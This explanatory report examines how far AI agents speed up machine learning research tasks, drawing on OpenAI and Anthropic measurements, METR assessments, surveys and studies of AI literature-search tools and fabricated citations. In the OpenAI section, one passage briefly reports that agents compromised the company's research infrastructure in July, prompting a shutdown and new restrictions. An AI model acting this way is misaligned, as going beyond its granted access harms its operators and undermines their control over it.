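# Which machine learning research tasks AI assistance speeds up most and least

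## What does machine learning research consist of, and what counts as a speed-up?

Machine learning researchers build and study computer programs that learn from data instead of following rules written out by a programmer. They now give part of this work to large language models, which are machine learning programs that read and write text and code. A model can write a page of working code in a minute, but its user may then need an afternoon to check whether the code tests the right thing. How much AI speeds up research therefore depends on the task and on what counts as a speed-up, since several common measures of AI's contribution do not measure time.

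### One project from idea to paper

Suppose a researcher suspects that a new learning-rate schedule would make language models learn faster. A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training feeds the model batches of examples from a dataset, here a collection of text, and after each batch shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, a number for how wrong the model's predictions are:

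new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × slope of the loss

A learning rate that is too high makes the loss fluctuate or diverge, and one that is too low makes training slow. Researchers therefore change the rate during training. A common schedule raises it linearly over the first steps (the warm-up), then gradually lowers it towards zero. The new idea is to lower the rate along a different curve.

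The researcher first reads to learn whether someone has already tried the idea, then decides whether it deserves computing time. Next, the researcher designs the experiment. The new schedule must be compared with a baseline, and for a fair comparison each schedule should use its own best peak learning rate. Finding those rates requires a sweep, a set of training runs that differ only in chosen settings. Testing every combination of two schedules, four peak rates and three random seeds takes 24 runs. A seed fixes the model's starting parameters and the order of the data.

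The schedule takes a dozen lines of code. The researcher also needs routine experiment code, including configuration files, launch scripts and the glue code that connects the schedule to the group's existing codebase. Someone must also prepare the dataset by removing duplicates and junk and keeping the test text out of the training text. The runs take place on GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once. If giving each part of the model its own rate slows every step, the researcher may write a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU, to recover the lost time.

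Mistakes at this stage can be silent errors, which are hard to see because the code still runs. For example, many codebases save memory by updating the parameters only once every four batches. If the learning rate schedule counts batches instead of updates, the learning rate falls four times too fast. The loss still goes down, but the comparison is worthless.

A training run is one execution of the process that fits a model to data, and it can last minutes or months. During the run, someone has to watch for failed machines and sudden jumps in the loss. Evaluation then tests the finished models on material they did not see in training. The researcher has to work out whether the gap between the schedules is larger than the gap between seeds, and whether it shrinks as models grow. This takes research judgement, which means deciding what to try, what a result means, and what to continue or stop.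 Finally, the researcher writes the paper and publishes the code so that others can attempt a reproduction, which means obtaining the reported results again.

AI can be used at any of these points, in different roles. In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) distinguish a consultant (a chatbot that answers questions), a typist (an editor plugin that writes code but does not run it), a collaborator and a research associate. The last two are agents, language models that work in steps, use tools such as a terminal, and act on the results. One sample request to a collaborator is to implement a learning-rate scheduler with linear warm-up. The agent reads the codebase, writes the code, runs it, and checks again if training behaves oddly. The researcher then reviews the result and assigns the next task. A research associate runs one experiment after another, following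 a plan that the researcher has set and periodically corrects. A screenshot in the guide shows one such session after more than eight hours, with six training runs in parallel and three scheduled checks on them.

### The six phases

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the development of AI, lists over sixty such tasks at a leading AI company, grouped into six phases. The list is modelled on O\*NET, the database that economists use to break American occupations into tasks. O\*NET itself is far too coarse for this purpose. For example, the first task it lists for a computer research scientist is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software".

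| Phase | What it covers | In the learning-rate project |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | whether the idea deserves GPU time; whether to go on to larger models |
| Design | research ideas and engineering specifications | the shape of the schedule, the baseline, the plan of the sweep |
| Build | code and datasets | scheduler, scripts, kernel, cleaned text, debugging |
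| Run | training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | launching 24 runs and watching over them |
| Analyse | experiments, models, deployment, outside work | comparing the schedules; reading and reproducing other people's papers |
| Communicate | findings, feedback, status, decisions | the paper, and the talks and messages along the way |

The phases don't always happen in order. Reading comes early in a project but fits best under analysis, and the researcher returns to "decide" after every surprising result. Some tasks on the list don't arise in small projects. Under "run", Epoch AI has separate groups of tasks for monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of machines healthy, and keeping public services up.

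Epoch AI split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work differently, putting writing code and collecting data under "designing experiments", so a figure for "design" can mean mostly coding in one scheme and mostly thinking in another.

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 2, the AI gives meaningful help while a person directs and reviews everything; at 4, it completes most of the task from a general request; at 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective, and they describe how much of the work the AI does rather than how much time it saves. An agent can write nearly all of a data-cleaning script and still save little time if someone then has to read thousands of cleaned documents to check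 that the script worked.

### Speed-up as a ratio of human time

The speed-up on a task is the time a person needs for it without AI, divided by the time the person spends on it with AI. The time with AI has four parts:

speed-up = time without AI ÷ (instructing + attending + checking + repairing)

Instructing means explaining the task and giving the agent context. Attending means waiting for the agent, watching it and answering its questions, when this keeps the person from other work. Checking means finding out whether the result is right, and repairing means fixing it, by hand or with further requests.

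Suppose the scheduler and its scripts would take the researcher two hours alone. With an agent, the researcher spends 10 minutes writing instructions, 5 attending to the agent, 15 checking its work and 10 repairing it. The total is 40 minutes instead of 120, a speed-up of 3. If the researcher reads a paper while the agent works for half an hour, that half hour does not count. An agent that worked instantly and made no mistakes would cut the human time to 25 minutes and raise the speed-up to 4.8. Only shorter instructions or quicker checks could raise it further. If the agent instead counts batches rather than updates, and the researcher misses the error and loses an eight-hour day to it on top of the 40 minutes, the speed-up falls to about 0.23, a slowdown by a factor of more than four. The time a person spends on a failed attempt also counts towards the time with AI on that task.

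Checking and repairing AI output is a regular part of using AI. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. They found that the scientists came back for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, the scientists did this more often when the request required more expertise.

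The cleanest way to measure a speed-up is to randomly assign comparable tasks to people with and without AI and time them. This has become harder as the tools have improved. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a second such trial with software developers and found increasing selection in which developers and tasks entered it. METR (2026) attributes this mainly to developers expecting more from AI, and partly to a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers also said that they now choose different tasks when they have an agent, and that the finished work differs in quality. When that happens, the speed-up ratio compares times for different work.

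### Four measures that are not speed-ups

Direct timing is slow and expensive, so most of the available evidence is of other kinds. The most common is the success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes. Its meaning depends on whether it includes tasks that needed intervention, where a human corrected the agent along the way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that more than half of the successes by agents at the company on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention.

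The best-known summary of success rates is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. METR then runs an agent on the same tasks, fits a curve that predicts success from length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, which METR measured in December 2025, the time horizon was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities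 are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

A horizon of five hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone, and agents usually finish much faster. Success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, a model from 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are cleaner than most research because they are self-contained, well specified and automatically scored. They also have good verifiability, meaning that results can be checked easily and reliably. The human times come from people new to the material, so a researcher who knows the codebase would often be quicker.

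Success rates measure what an agent can do, and delegating a task on which agents always fail is unlikely to speed it up much. To convert success rates into time saved, METR (2026) says one would also have to record how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand. Halving the number of interventions may not halve the human work, because the remaining failures are probably more complicated.

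Shares of agent activity are good evidence of what people choose to delegate. OpenAI sorted the tokens (words or pieces of words) that its researchers' coding agents produced into Epoch AI's phases, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. But token counts don't measure how much time an agent saves. A rambling attempt at a plot uses more tokens than a one-line fix that keeps a week of training from being wasted, and the agent in Zimmer and colleagues' screenshot used none while it waited for its next check.

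A task's share of working time is closer to what we want to measure, but it is also easy to misread. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) examines how total output changes when AI speeds up tasks that fill a given share of a person's time. The answer depends heavily on whether one measures that share before or after AI arrives. Suppose AI makes the tasks five times faster, their share is 20%, and the person keeps doing all tasks in the same proportions. If the tasks filled 20% of the time before AI, the same work now takes 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84 of the time, and output rises by 19%. If they fill 20% of the time now, with AI, the same work would have taken 0.8 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 times as long without it, and output has risen by 80%.

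Output, such as lines of code or number of experiments, is the easiest thing to count. An increase can show that a bottleneck has moved, but not that the extra output was worth having or that AI caused it. For example, an agent may write more lines than a person would for the same function. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and adds that its computing power had also grown significantly. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) lists agent usage under "inputs" and lines of code under "outputs"; neither is a ratio of human times.

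Self-reported hours saved seem the closest measure of a speed-up, and they cover work that no benchmark does. One weakness is that people judge their own time badly. In METR's first trial, experienced developers using early-2025 tools believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It cited the sample size, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and the same difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

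The other weakness, which perfect memory would not fix, is that AI changes which tasks people do. A researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten by hand, and truthfully report nine hours saved, though without AI nobody would have built it. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) model a person who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value from it. The gain in value is at least the gain on old tasks (how much faster the person could now do the former mix of work), since the person could have kept to that mix. It is at most the gain on new tasks (how much longer today's mix would have taken without AI). They call tasks like the dashboard, where this upper limit is far above the real gain in value, "Cadillac tasks". For this reason, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they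 were creating as well as how much faster they worked. In an analysis of coding-agent transcripts, METR (2026) likewise treats the estimated time saving as a soft upper bound on the true gain.

A large speed-up on some tasks can produce a much smaller gain in total output. In an example from METR (2026), AI cuts the time for the tasks people bring to it by 80%, a fivefold speed-up. A standard economic formula then gives a gain in total output of only about 17% (0.11 × ln 5, where 0.11 is the weight of those tasks in the total). METR thinks even that is probably too high, because the requests people bring to a chatbot are not typical of the broader groups of tasks they are used to represent.

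A large speed-up on one task may shorten a whole project only a little, because the other tasks take as long as before. If writing experiment code takes 20 of the learning-rate project's 100 working hours, doing it ten times faster still leaves 82 hours of work. Training runs also take the same GPU time however fast the researcher works. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model that gives labour and experiment computing equal weight. In that model, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the desired speed-up in discoveries, so doubling the pace of discoveries requires a fourfold speed-up in labour.

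## What do measurements across many research tasks show?

Agents at OpenAI can usually monitor a training run without help, but they usually fail or need help when writing the code that serves a finished model to users. From August 1 to October 18, 2026, they succeeded without intervention on an estimated 79% of monitoring tasks but only 25% of tasks in inference and serving code, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), an account of OpenAI's November report. Because both figures come from the same organisation, period and measure, they are better for comparing tasks than results from separate studies, which use different agents and different standards of success.

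### Success rates at OpenAI

Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it, and serving means doing this for many users at once. Serving code has to fit the model's structure and the chips it runs on, and stay fast and within memory when thousands of requests arrive together. Code that answers one test request correctly can still fail in real use. Monitoring is a narrower job, in which the agent reads the loss and other measurements from a run in progress and looks for problems. Task length may also explain part of the gap, if a typical monitoring task would take a person half an hour and a typical piece of serving code a whole day.

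These percentages are not speed-ups, but a simple model gives a rough idea of what they imply. Suppose that a person instructs the agent and checks its work every time, and does the whole task by hand whenever the agent fails. Then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (overhead + failure rate)

where the overhead is the time for instructing, attending and checking, as a fraction of the time the task takes without AI. For a three-hour task with half an hour of overhead, that fraction is one sixth. A success rate of 79% then gives a speed-up of about 2.7, and a success rate of 25% gives about 1.1. With no overhead at all, the figures would be 4.8 and 1.3.

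In this model, delegation saves time only if the agent's success rate is higher than the overhead fraction. For example, an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time slows people down if instructing it and checking its work take more than a quarter of the time the task takes by hand. The model underestimates the time saved when a failed attempt leaves usable code or can be fixed with one correction, and overestimates it when the person doesn't notice the failure.

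OpenAI also grouped the delegated tasks by how long they would take a person. EconoTimes reports that agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, so the October agents completed a larger share of the longer tasks than the March agents did of the shorter ones. In the simple model, with an overhead of one sixth, the rise from 23% to 46% increases the speed-up from about 1.1 to 1.4.

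Doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by 10 or 11 percentage points in both months. The success rate was 54 points lower on serving code than on monitoring code. If each doubling lowers the rate by about the same amount, length alone would explain that gap only if the serving tasks were about thirty times as long as the monitoring tasks. This is a crude extrapolation from two data points, but it suggests the kind of work matters too.

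OpenAI's way of judging success favours tasks with clear outcomes. In the method it described in September, an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company counted only tasks whose true outcome it could determine. It also left out data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 30 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 40 remain uncertain. The reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The record of a session usually shows whether a script runs, while the conclusion of an analysis may stay in doubt for months, so the exclusion of uncertain outcomes probably removes more open-ended work than routine work. OpenAI updated its method when it compared March with October, and its September and November figures don't form one series.

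The rise since March may partly reflect better choices about what to delegate, as OpenAI cautions. Suppose an agent completes half of the clear-cut tasks of a given length and a tenth of the vague ones, and never improves. Its success rate is about 23% if a third of the tasks researchers give it are clear-cut, and 46% if nine tenths are. Sorting tasks by length does not remove this effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in how clear they are. Changes in what researchers delegate can also hide progress. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks than before, which would by itself lower the success rate.

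Working conditions also changed during these months. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It restored the service with significant new restrictions, and teams had to rearrange their work. OpenAI estimates that work on safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, grew by 77% from January through September. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI linked this growth to new hires, staff transfers and the aftermath of a security incident in July. The people who delegated tasks in October were therefore doing somewhat different jobs from those who delegated tasks in March.

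The agents themselves probably did improve, though how much is uncertain. A shift towards easier tasks would have to be drastic to double the success rate on its own, as the example suggests, and the rate rose in both length bands.

The success rate would be much higher if it included tasks with interventions, since more than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved one. The distinction between success with and without intervention also helps to interpret OpenAI's announcement in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can complete well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. An agent can meet that definition and still fail to finish most half-day tasks alone, because the definition allows for direction and assumes a well-defined task.

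### How researchers at OpenAI use agents

Success rates cover only the tasks people choose to delegate. The token counts OpenAI published in September give some idea of what those tasks are. In January, most activity was in research and infrastructure code, which belongs to the "build" phase. By August, activity had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring runs. The growth in technical help fits with a decline in questions to one of the company's main human support channels.

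High-level planning may account for so few tokens because agents plan badly, because people prefer to keep the decisions, or because a one-page plan can determine what thousands of lines of code will do. The first two explanations have some support. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement, and the company writes that people still set its priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI also counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers, so the token shares describe a whole research organisation rather than a scientist's typical day.

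Agent work at OpenAI has grown very quickly. Before June 2026, the company's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. In October, they ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That month, more than two thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once.

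Daily use, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, rose along with running time. It went from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October for the median researcher, and from over $7,000 to $23,000 for researchers at the 90th percentile. Part of this increase may reflect more expensive models or changes in how the agents work rather than more delegation.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people without them. The 5.7 agent workdays per researcher would then add about as much as two thirds of an extra colleague.

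The comparison is rough because the question was hypothetical and a team that suddenly lost its agents would also lose time adjusting. Still, it shows that running time is a poor guide to the value of the work. Respondents were also willing to give up a smaller share of their computing power than of their colleagues, which suggests that computing power was scarcer, a shortage that faster coding does little to relieve.

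### The share of work that AI leads at Anthropic

OpenAI's success rates leave out every task that researchers don't delegate to AI. Anthropic has tried to measure automation across all of its AI research and development, including those tasks. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much of this work AI performs, how well people oversee Anthropic's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. To rate how much of the work AI performs, Anthropic uses Epoch AI's automation levels, which run from AL0 to AL5. AI takes no part in the work at AL0, assists or collaborates from AL1 to AL3, leads under a person's supervision at AL4, and works alone at AL5.

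One case that Anthropic describes is close to AL4. Claude, the company's AI model, finds out why a pipeline has broken, repairs it, tests the repair, and then asks an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer still makes that decision but no longer does any of the earlier steps.

Anthropic identified its staff's tasks from internal work records, workplace chats on Slack and other documents from July 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company extracted about 15,000 tasks and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 entries, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model used the findings to assign the automation levels.

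The index weights tasks by the hours people spend on them, as The Rundown AI notes. Suppose people spend 50 hours a week writing experiment code, 30 analysing results and 20 planning, and AI leads only the coding. AI then leads 50% of the work by this measure, though only one of the three tasks.

An index weighted by current hours can understate how much of the former work AI has taken over, for the same reason as in Cunningham's analysis of time shares. If AI's lead cuts coding from 50 hours to 10 while the other tasks still take 50, coding makes up only 10 of the 60 hours. An index based on the new hours would show AI leading 17% of the work, even though AI has become more useful.

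By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work that Anthropic measured was at the level of collaboration or above, and none had reached AL5. Subtracting the share that Claude led leaves more than 64% at the level of collaboration, where AI contributes but does not lead, so people still did more than supervise on most of the work.

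The growth from under 1% to 26% in six months may look more sudden than the underlying change. A task counts as led only once it reaches AL4. If AI does a little more of a task each month, the task adds nothing to the figure until it reaches AL4, and then it adds its full weight. Many tasks may have been just below AL4 in February.

Another weakness is that Claude helped to rate its own contribution. The separate grader gives some protection against error, but two versions of the same model may make the same mistakes. Written records of research are also incomplete. They cover coding sessions in detail but may omit a conversation in which two researchers decide to drop a project. If the sample lacks such conversations, which happen without AI, the index overstates the share of work that AI leads.

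Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI is further along. OpenAI's figure is the share of delegated tasks of a certain length that agents completed without intervention. If researchers delegated half of all tasks of that length, agents would complete only 23% of the total without intervention. Anthropic's figure covers all kinds of work and allows for supervision.

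An outside assessment by METR gives some support to the view that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research overall. METR had extensive access to the company and estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI points out that this was not a controlled experiment and that the gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

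METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot check the central judgement without it. The estimate also concerns how fast models improve, so it cannot establish which research tasks AI speeds up.

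### Researchers' own estimates

Surveys can cover work that agent logs don't record. In an earlier survey, from 2025, engineers and researchers at Anthropic said they used Claude most often to fix errors in code and to learn about the codebase. They reported using it in 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive, two to three times their estimate from a year before. If the 60% refers to their current working time, and they would have done the same tasks without AI, Claude sped up the assisted part by a factor of about 1.8 (0.4 + 0.6 × 1.8 ≈ 1.5).

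That last assumption fails for about 27% of the work they did with Claude, which was made up of tasks they would not otherwise have done. So 1.8 is probably higher than the real gain.

The staff also reported spending slightly less time on each category of task while producing considerably more. The speed-up could be large even though the time saved was small, because people who work the same number of hours may use the time they save to do more of the same task. Someone who fixes each bug twice as fast may fix twice as many, and asking about their total debugging time would then show no speed-up. Asking about output would count the extra fixes as a gain even if those bugs were hardly worth fixing.

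### The figures side by side

The rows in this table measure different things, so a higher percentage does not necessarily mean a larger speed-up.

| Task | Measure | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Success without intervention at OpenAI (EconoTimes) | 79%, August to October 2026 | The tasks may be shorter than other delegated tasks |
| Inference and serving code | Success without intervention at OpenAI (EconoTimes) | 25%, August to October 2026 | Failures may still leave usable code |
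| Delegated tasks of 2 to 4 hours | Success without intervention at OpenAI (EconoTimes) | 23% in March, 46% in October | Researchers may have changed what they delegate |
| Delegated tasks of 4 to 8 hours | Success without intervention at OpenAI (EconoTimes) | 13% in March, 35% in October | Same as above; the human times are estimates |
| High-level planning | Share of agents' output tokens (OpenAI) | Minimal, January to August 2026 | Important plans can be short |
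| All AI research and development at Anthropic | Share that Claude leads, weighted by human time (IT之家) | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | Claude made the ratings |
| Whole teams' work at OpenAI | Headcount that the median respondent would give up to keep agents (The Rundown AI) | 40% | The choice was hypothetical |
| All work by Anthropic's engineers and researchers | Self-reported gain in productivity (Anthropic) | 50%, in 2025 | Part of the work would not have happened without AI |

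## Does AI make literature search faster?

AI search tools find relevant papers that a single query to an ordinary search engine misses. The evidence that they save researchers time is much weaker and mostly self-reported. The time saved depends on how much checking the results need, which differs between three uses of literature search. The first is finding papers of a known kind, such as comparisons of learning-rate schedules on language models. The second is surveying a whole area, where a researcher can safely miss a few papers but not a major line of work. The third is establishing that nobody has published a particular idea, which is the hardest result to check because a search that finds nothing can mean that the idea is new or that the search was poor.

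### How a deep research tool works

A deep research tool is an agent that repeatedly searches the web or a database of papers and then writes a report with citations. Suppose the researcher from the learning-rate project asks one for papers that compare ways of lowering the learning rate in language models, but not work on image models.

The tool first splits the question into parts. *Towards Recursive Self-Evolving Agentic Literature Retrieval* (Du, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces and tests PaSaMaster, a system in which a large model turns the request into a search plan and a checklist of conditions. If the model interprets the request too narrowly, every later step searches in the wrong place. The tool then sends queries to one or more databases. It cannot find a paper that the databases lack, and it may miss one that uses different words from the query, such as "annealing" or "cooldown"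 instead of "decay".

Next, the tool ranks the results and keeps the best. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) is a system that answers questions from a large store of papers. The version that *Lacuna* (2026) used as a comparison retrieves 100 candidates and has a second model reorder them, so it misses a relevant paper in 101st place. If the ranking uses only titles and abstracts, a paper that compares schedules in an appendix will look irrelevant. The tool then reads passages from the remaining papers to check whether each paper meets the conditions, and it can reject one that does if it reads the wrong passage.

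Many tools also follow citations. *PaperScout* (2026) describes an agent that chooses at each step between running a new search and collecting the references of a paper it has already found. Following references can recover papers with unfamiliar vocabulary, but never work newer than the starting paper. If the starting paper is off topic, its references usually are too. Some systems repeat the whole process, such as PaSaMaster, which uses the papers from one round to revise its interpretation of the request before the next.

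Finally, the tool writes a summary with citations. Here it can leave out a paper it found, attach a claim to the wrong paper, or get the details of a reference wrong.

### Recall and precision

Two measures describe how well a search worked:

recall = relevant papers found ÷ all relevant papers that exist

precision = relevant papers found ÷ all papers returned

Suppose 40 papers compare learning-rate schedules on language models, and an AI search tool returns 50 papers, 26 of which are relevant. Its recall is 26/40, or 65%, and its precision is 26/50, or 52%. At two minutes per abstract, the researcher needs 100 minutes to go through the list and discard the 24 irrelevant papers. Low recall is harder to notice than low precision, because the list doesn't include the 14 relevant papers that the tool missed. The researcher may not learn about them until a reviewer points one out.

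### How many relevant papers do the tools find?

*LitSearch* (2024) tests how well search systems find papers of a known kind, using 597 hand-checked literature questions. Google performed poorly on them. *SearchGym* (2026) reports a system that searched 64,183 documents and placed the correct paper in its first ten results for 40% of the questions and in its first hundred for 70%. The system mainly compares the meaning of the question with that of each document, and doesn't search repeatedly as an agent would. Its errors are easy to detect because a researcher who knows what kind of paper to expect can recognise it from the abstract.

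Surveying a research area requires finding many papers. *ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested search systems on this task with 1,111 computer science questions. The best complete system, PaperScout, reached a recall of 35%, compared with 10% for a single Google Scholar query. Pan and several of the same colleagues also built PaperScout, so they were partly testing their own work.

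They also gave several general-purpose models the same search tools and a set of 100 questions that researchers had reviewed by hand. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol did best, with a recall of 65%. It sent many short queries, made about 64 tool calls per question and looked at roughly 1,100 candidate papers. Its recall was 82% when the question named a dataset or an experimental setting, but only 41% when the question set boundaries on what to include. The agents had particular trouble with exclusions. When a question asked for work on remote replication but not local replication, three search agents treated the excluded topic as a keyword, and none of them found any of the eight relevant papers.

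True recall may be lower than these figures because the list of correct answers may be incomplete. Pan and colleagues built the list by automated search and had language models judge the titles and abstracts. Three experts rechecked a sample and confirmed 86% of the papers that the models had marked as full matches. But any paper that the automated search missed was left off the list, so agents lost no points for missing it too.

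Du and colleagues used 244 requests from 38 disciplines, so their results are not specific to machine learning. One request was for empirical studies of a particular training method for medical images, published in three named journals within a range of dates. The table gives results for the first 20 papers each system returned.

| System | Recall | Precision | Papers that did not exist or had wrong details |
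|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0% |
| OpenScholar | 11.7% | 8.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 with search tools | 25.3% | 16.8% | 5.7% |
| Google Scholar Labs (an AI search service) | 29.0% | 18.8% | 0% |
| PaSaMaster | 33.2% | 23.5% | 0% |

Even PaSaMaster, whose developers ran this comparison, missed two thirds of the relevant papers. In most of these systems' results, four of every five papers failed at least one condition, so the researcher would still have had a lot of sorting to do.

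Neither study gave the same questions to a person. A researcher using Google Scholar would reword an unsuccessful query and follow references, much as the agents do. The agents did better than a single query, but these results don't show whether they do better than a patient researcher or how much of the researcher's time they save.

### How much time do they save?

*AISSISTANT* (2025) reports measured times for five people with advanced degrees in data science on a whole workflow for producing review and perspective papers. They took 99 minutes by hand and 34 minutes with an AI system, a speed-up of about 2.9 times. The sample is very small, and search is only one step in the workflow.

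Other figures are users' own estimates. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), participants tried CoSLR, an AI system for systematic literature reviews. Nearly half expected it to save between 25% and 50% of their usual time, a speed-up of 1.3 to 2 times, and another 27% expected to save more. However, the question had no option for saving no time. On a separate question that included such an option, 67% said the system greatly reduced the time they needed to understand documents, and 5% said they needed the same time or longer. These answers are weak evidence, because the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. About 70% of the participants also wanted more chances to intervene by hand, which would reduce the time saved.

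*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) distinguishes two views of time saved. The "stopwatch view" counts time only until the draft is finished, while the "ledger view" compares two whole workflows up to the point where someone uses the result. On the ledger view, a tool that writes a survey in ten minutes has not yet saved any time. Some of the work may only have moved from writing to checking, or from the researcher to whoever finds the mistakes.

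### Fabricated references

A fabricated reference, often called a hallucinated citation, describes a paper that does not exist. Language models produce them because they can easily generate a plausible title, likely authors and a well-known conference without looking anything up. Tools that only return records from a database of real papers avoid the problem, as the zeros in the table show. Web search does not eliminate it. When Du and colleagues gave models search tools, between 5.7% and 32.7% of papers, depending on the model, did not exist or had wrong details.

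Web addresses have the same weakness. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the links in answers from ten models and agents from 2025 or earlier. Between 3% and 13% of the links were dead and had no record in the Internet Archive, so they had probably never existed. The rate was 3.5% for OpenAI's deep research tool and 13.3% for Google's. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program for testing links, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1%. This check takes almost no human time, but it doesn't show whether the linked page supports the claim.

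Some fabricated references get into published research. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three language processing conferences and found that the share with at least one fabricated reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers that had passed peer review at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and found 100 fabricated references in 53 of them. AI may not have caused every case, since authors can also copy bad entries from reference managers or search engines.

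Non-existent references are a small share of all references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references and counted the titles they could not match to any known work. Some titles fail to match because of ordinary errors such as misspellings, so Zhao and colleagues subtracted the rate from before language models were widely used. On the preprint server arXiv, the increase over that earlier rate reached 0.39% of references by August 2025. They estimate that 79% of non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators.

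Audits can also be badly wrong. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, corrected an earlier report by the same author, which had found that 17.0% of the references in 50 surveys of language models could not be traced. The software had garbled references while extracting them from PDF files. When İlter read the bibliographies from the original source files, only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated. Nine of the 13 mixed parts of real papers with invented details. One had the correct identifier for a real paper, Self-Refine, but invented authors and a changed title, so checking only that the identifier exists would not have caught it.

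Because fabricated references are rare, most of the references people check are real. Sakai and colleagues had to examine 2,950 suspicious papers by hand to find 295 with a fabricated reference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, confirmed 30 fabrications among 464 candidates. Automatic checkers help only partly. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checkers on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 good references but missed 15 bad ones.

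If a paper has 40 references, about the median in Sakai and colleagues' sample, and each takes two minutes to confirm, checking them all takes 80 minutes. An automatic checker that wrongly flags half of the good references, as RefChecker did, would still leave the researcher with about 40 minutes of checking, even if no references were fabricated. This checking adds time only for researchers who would otherwise cite papers without opening them.

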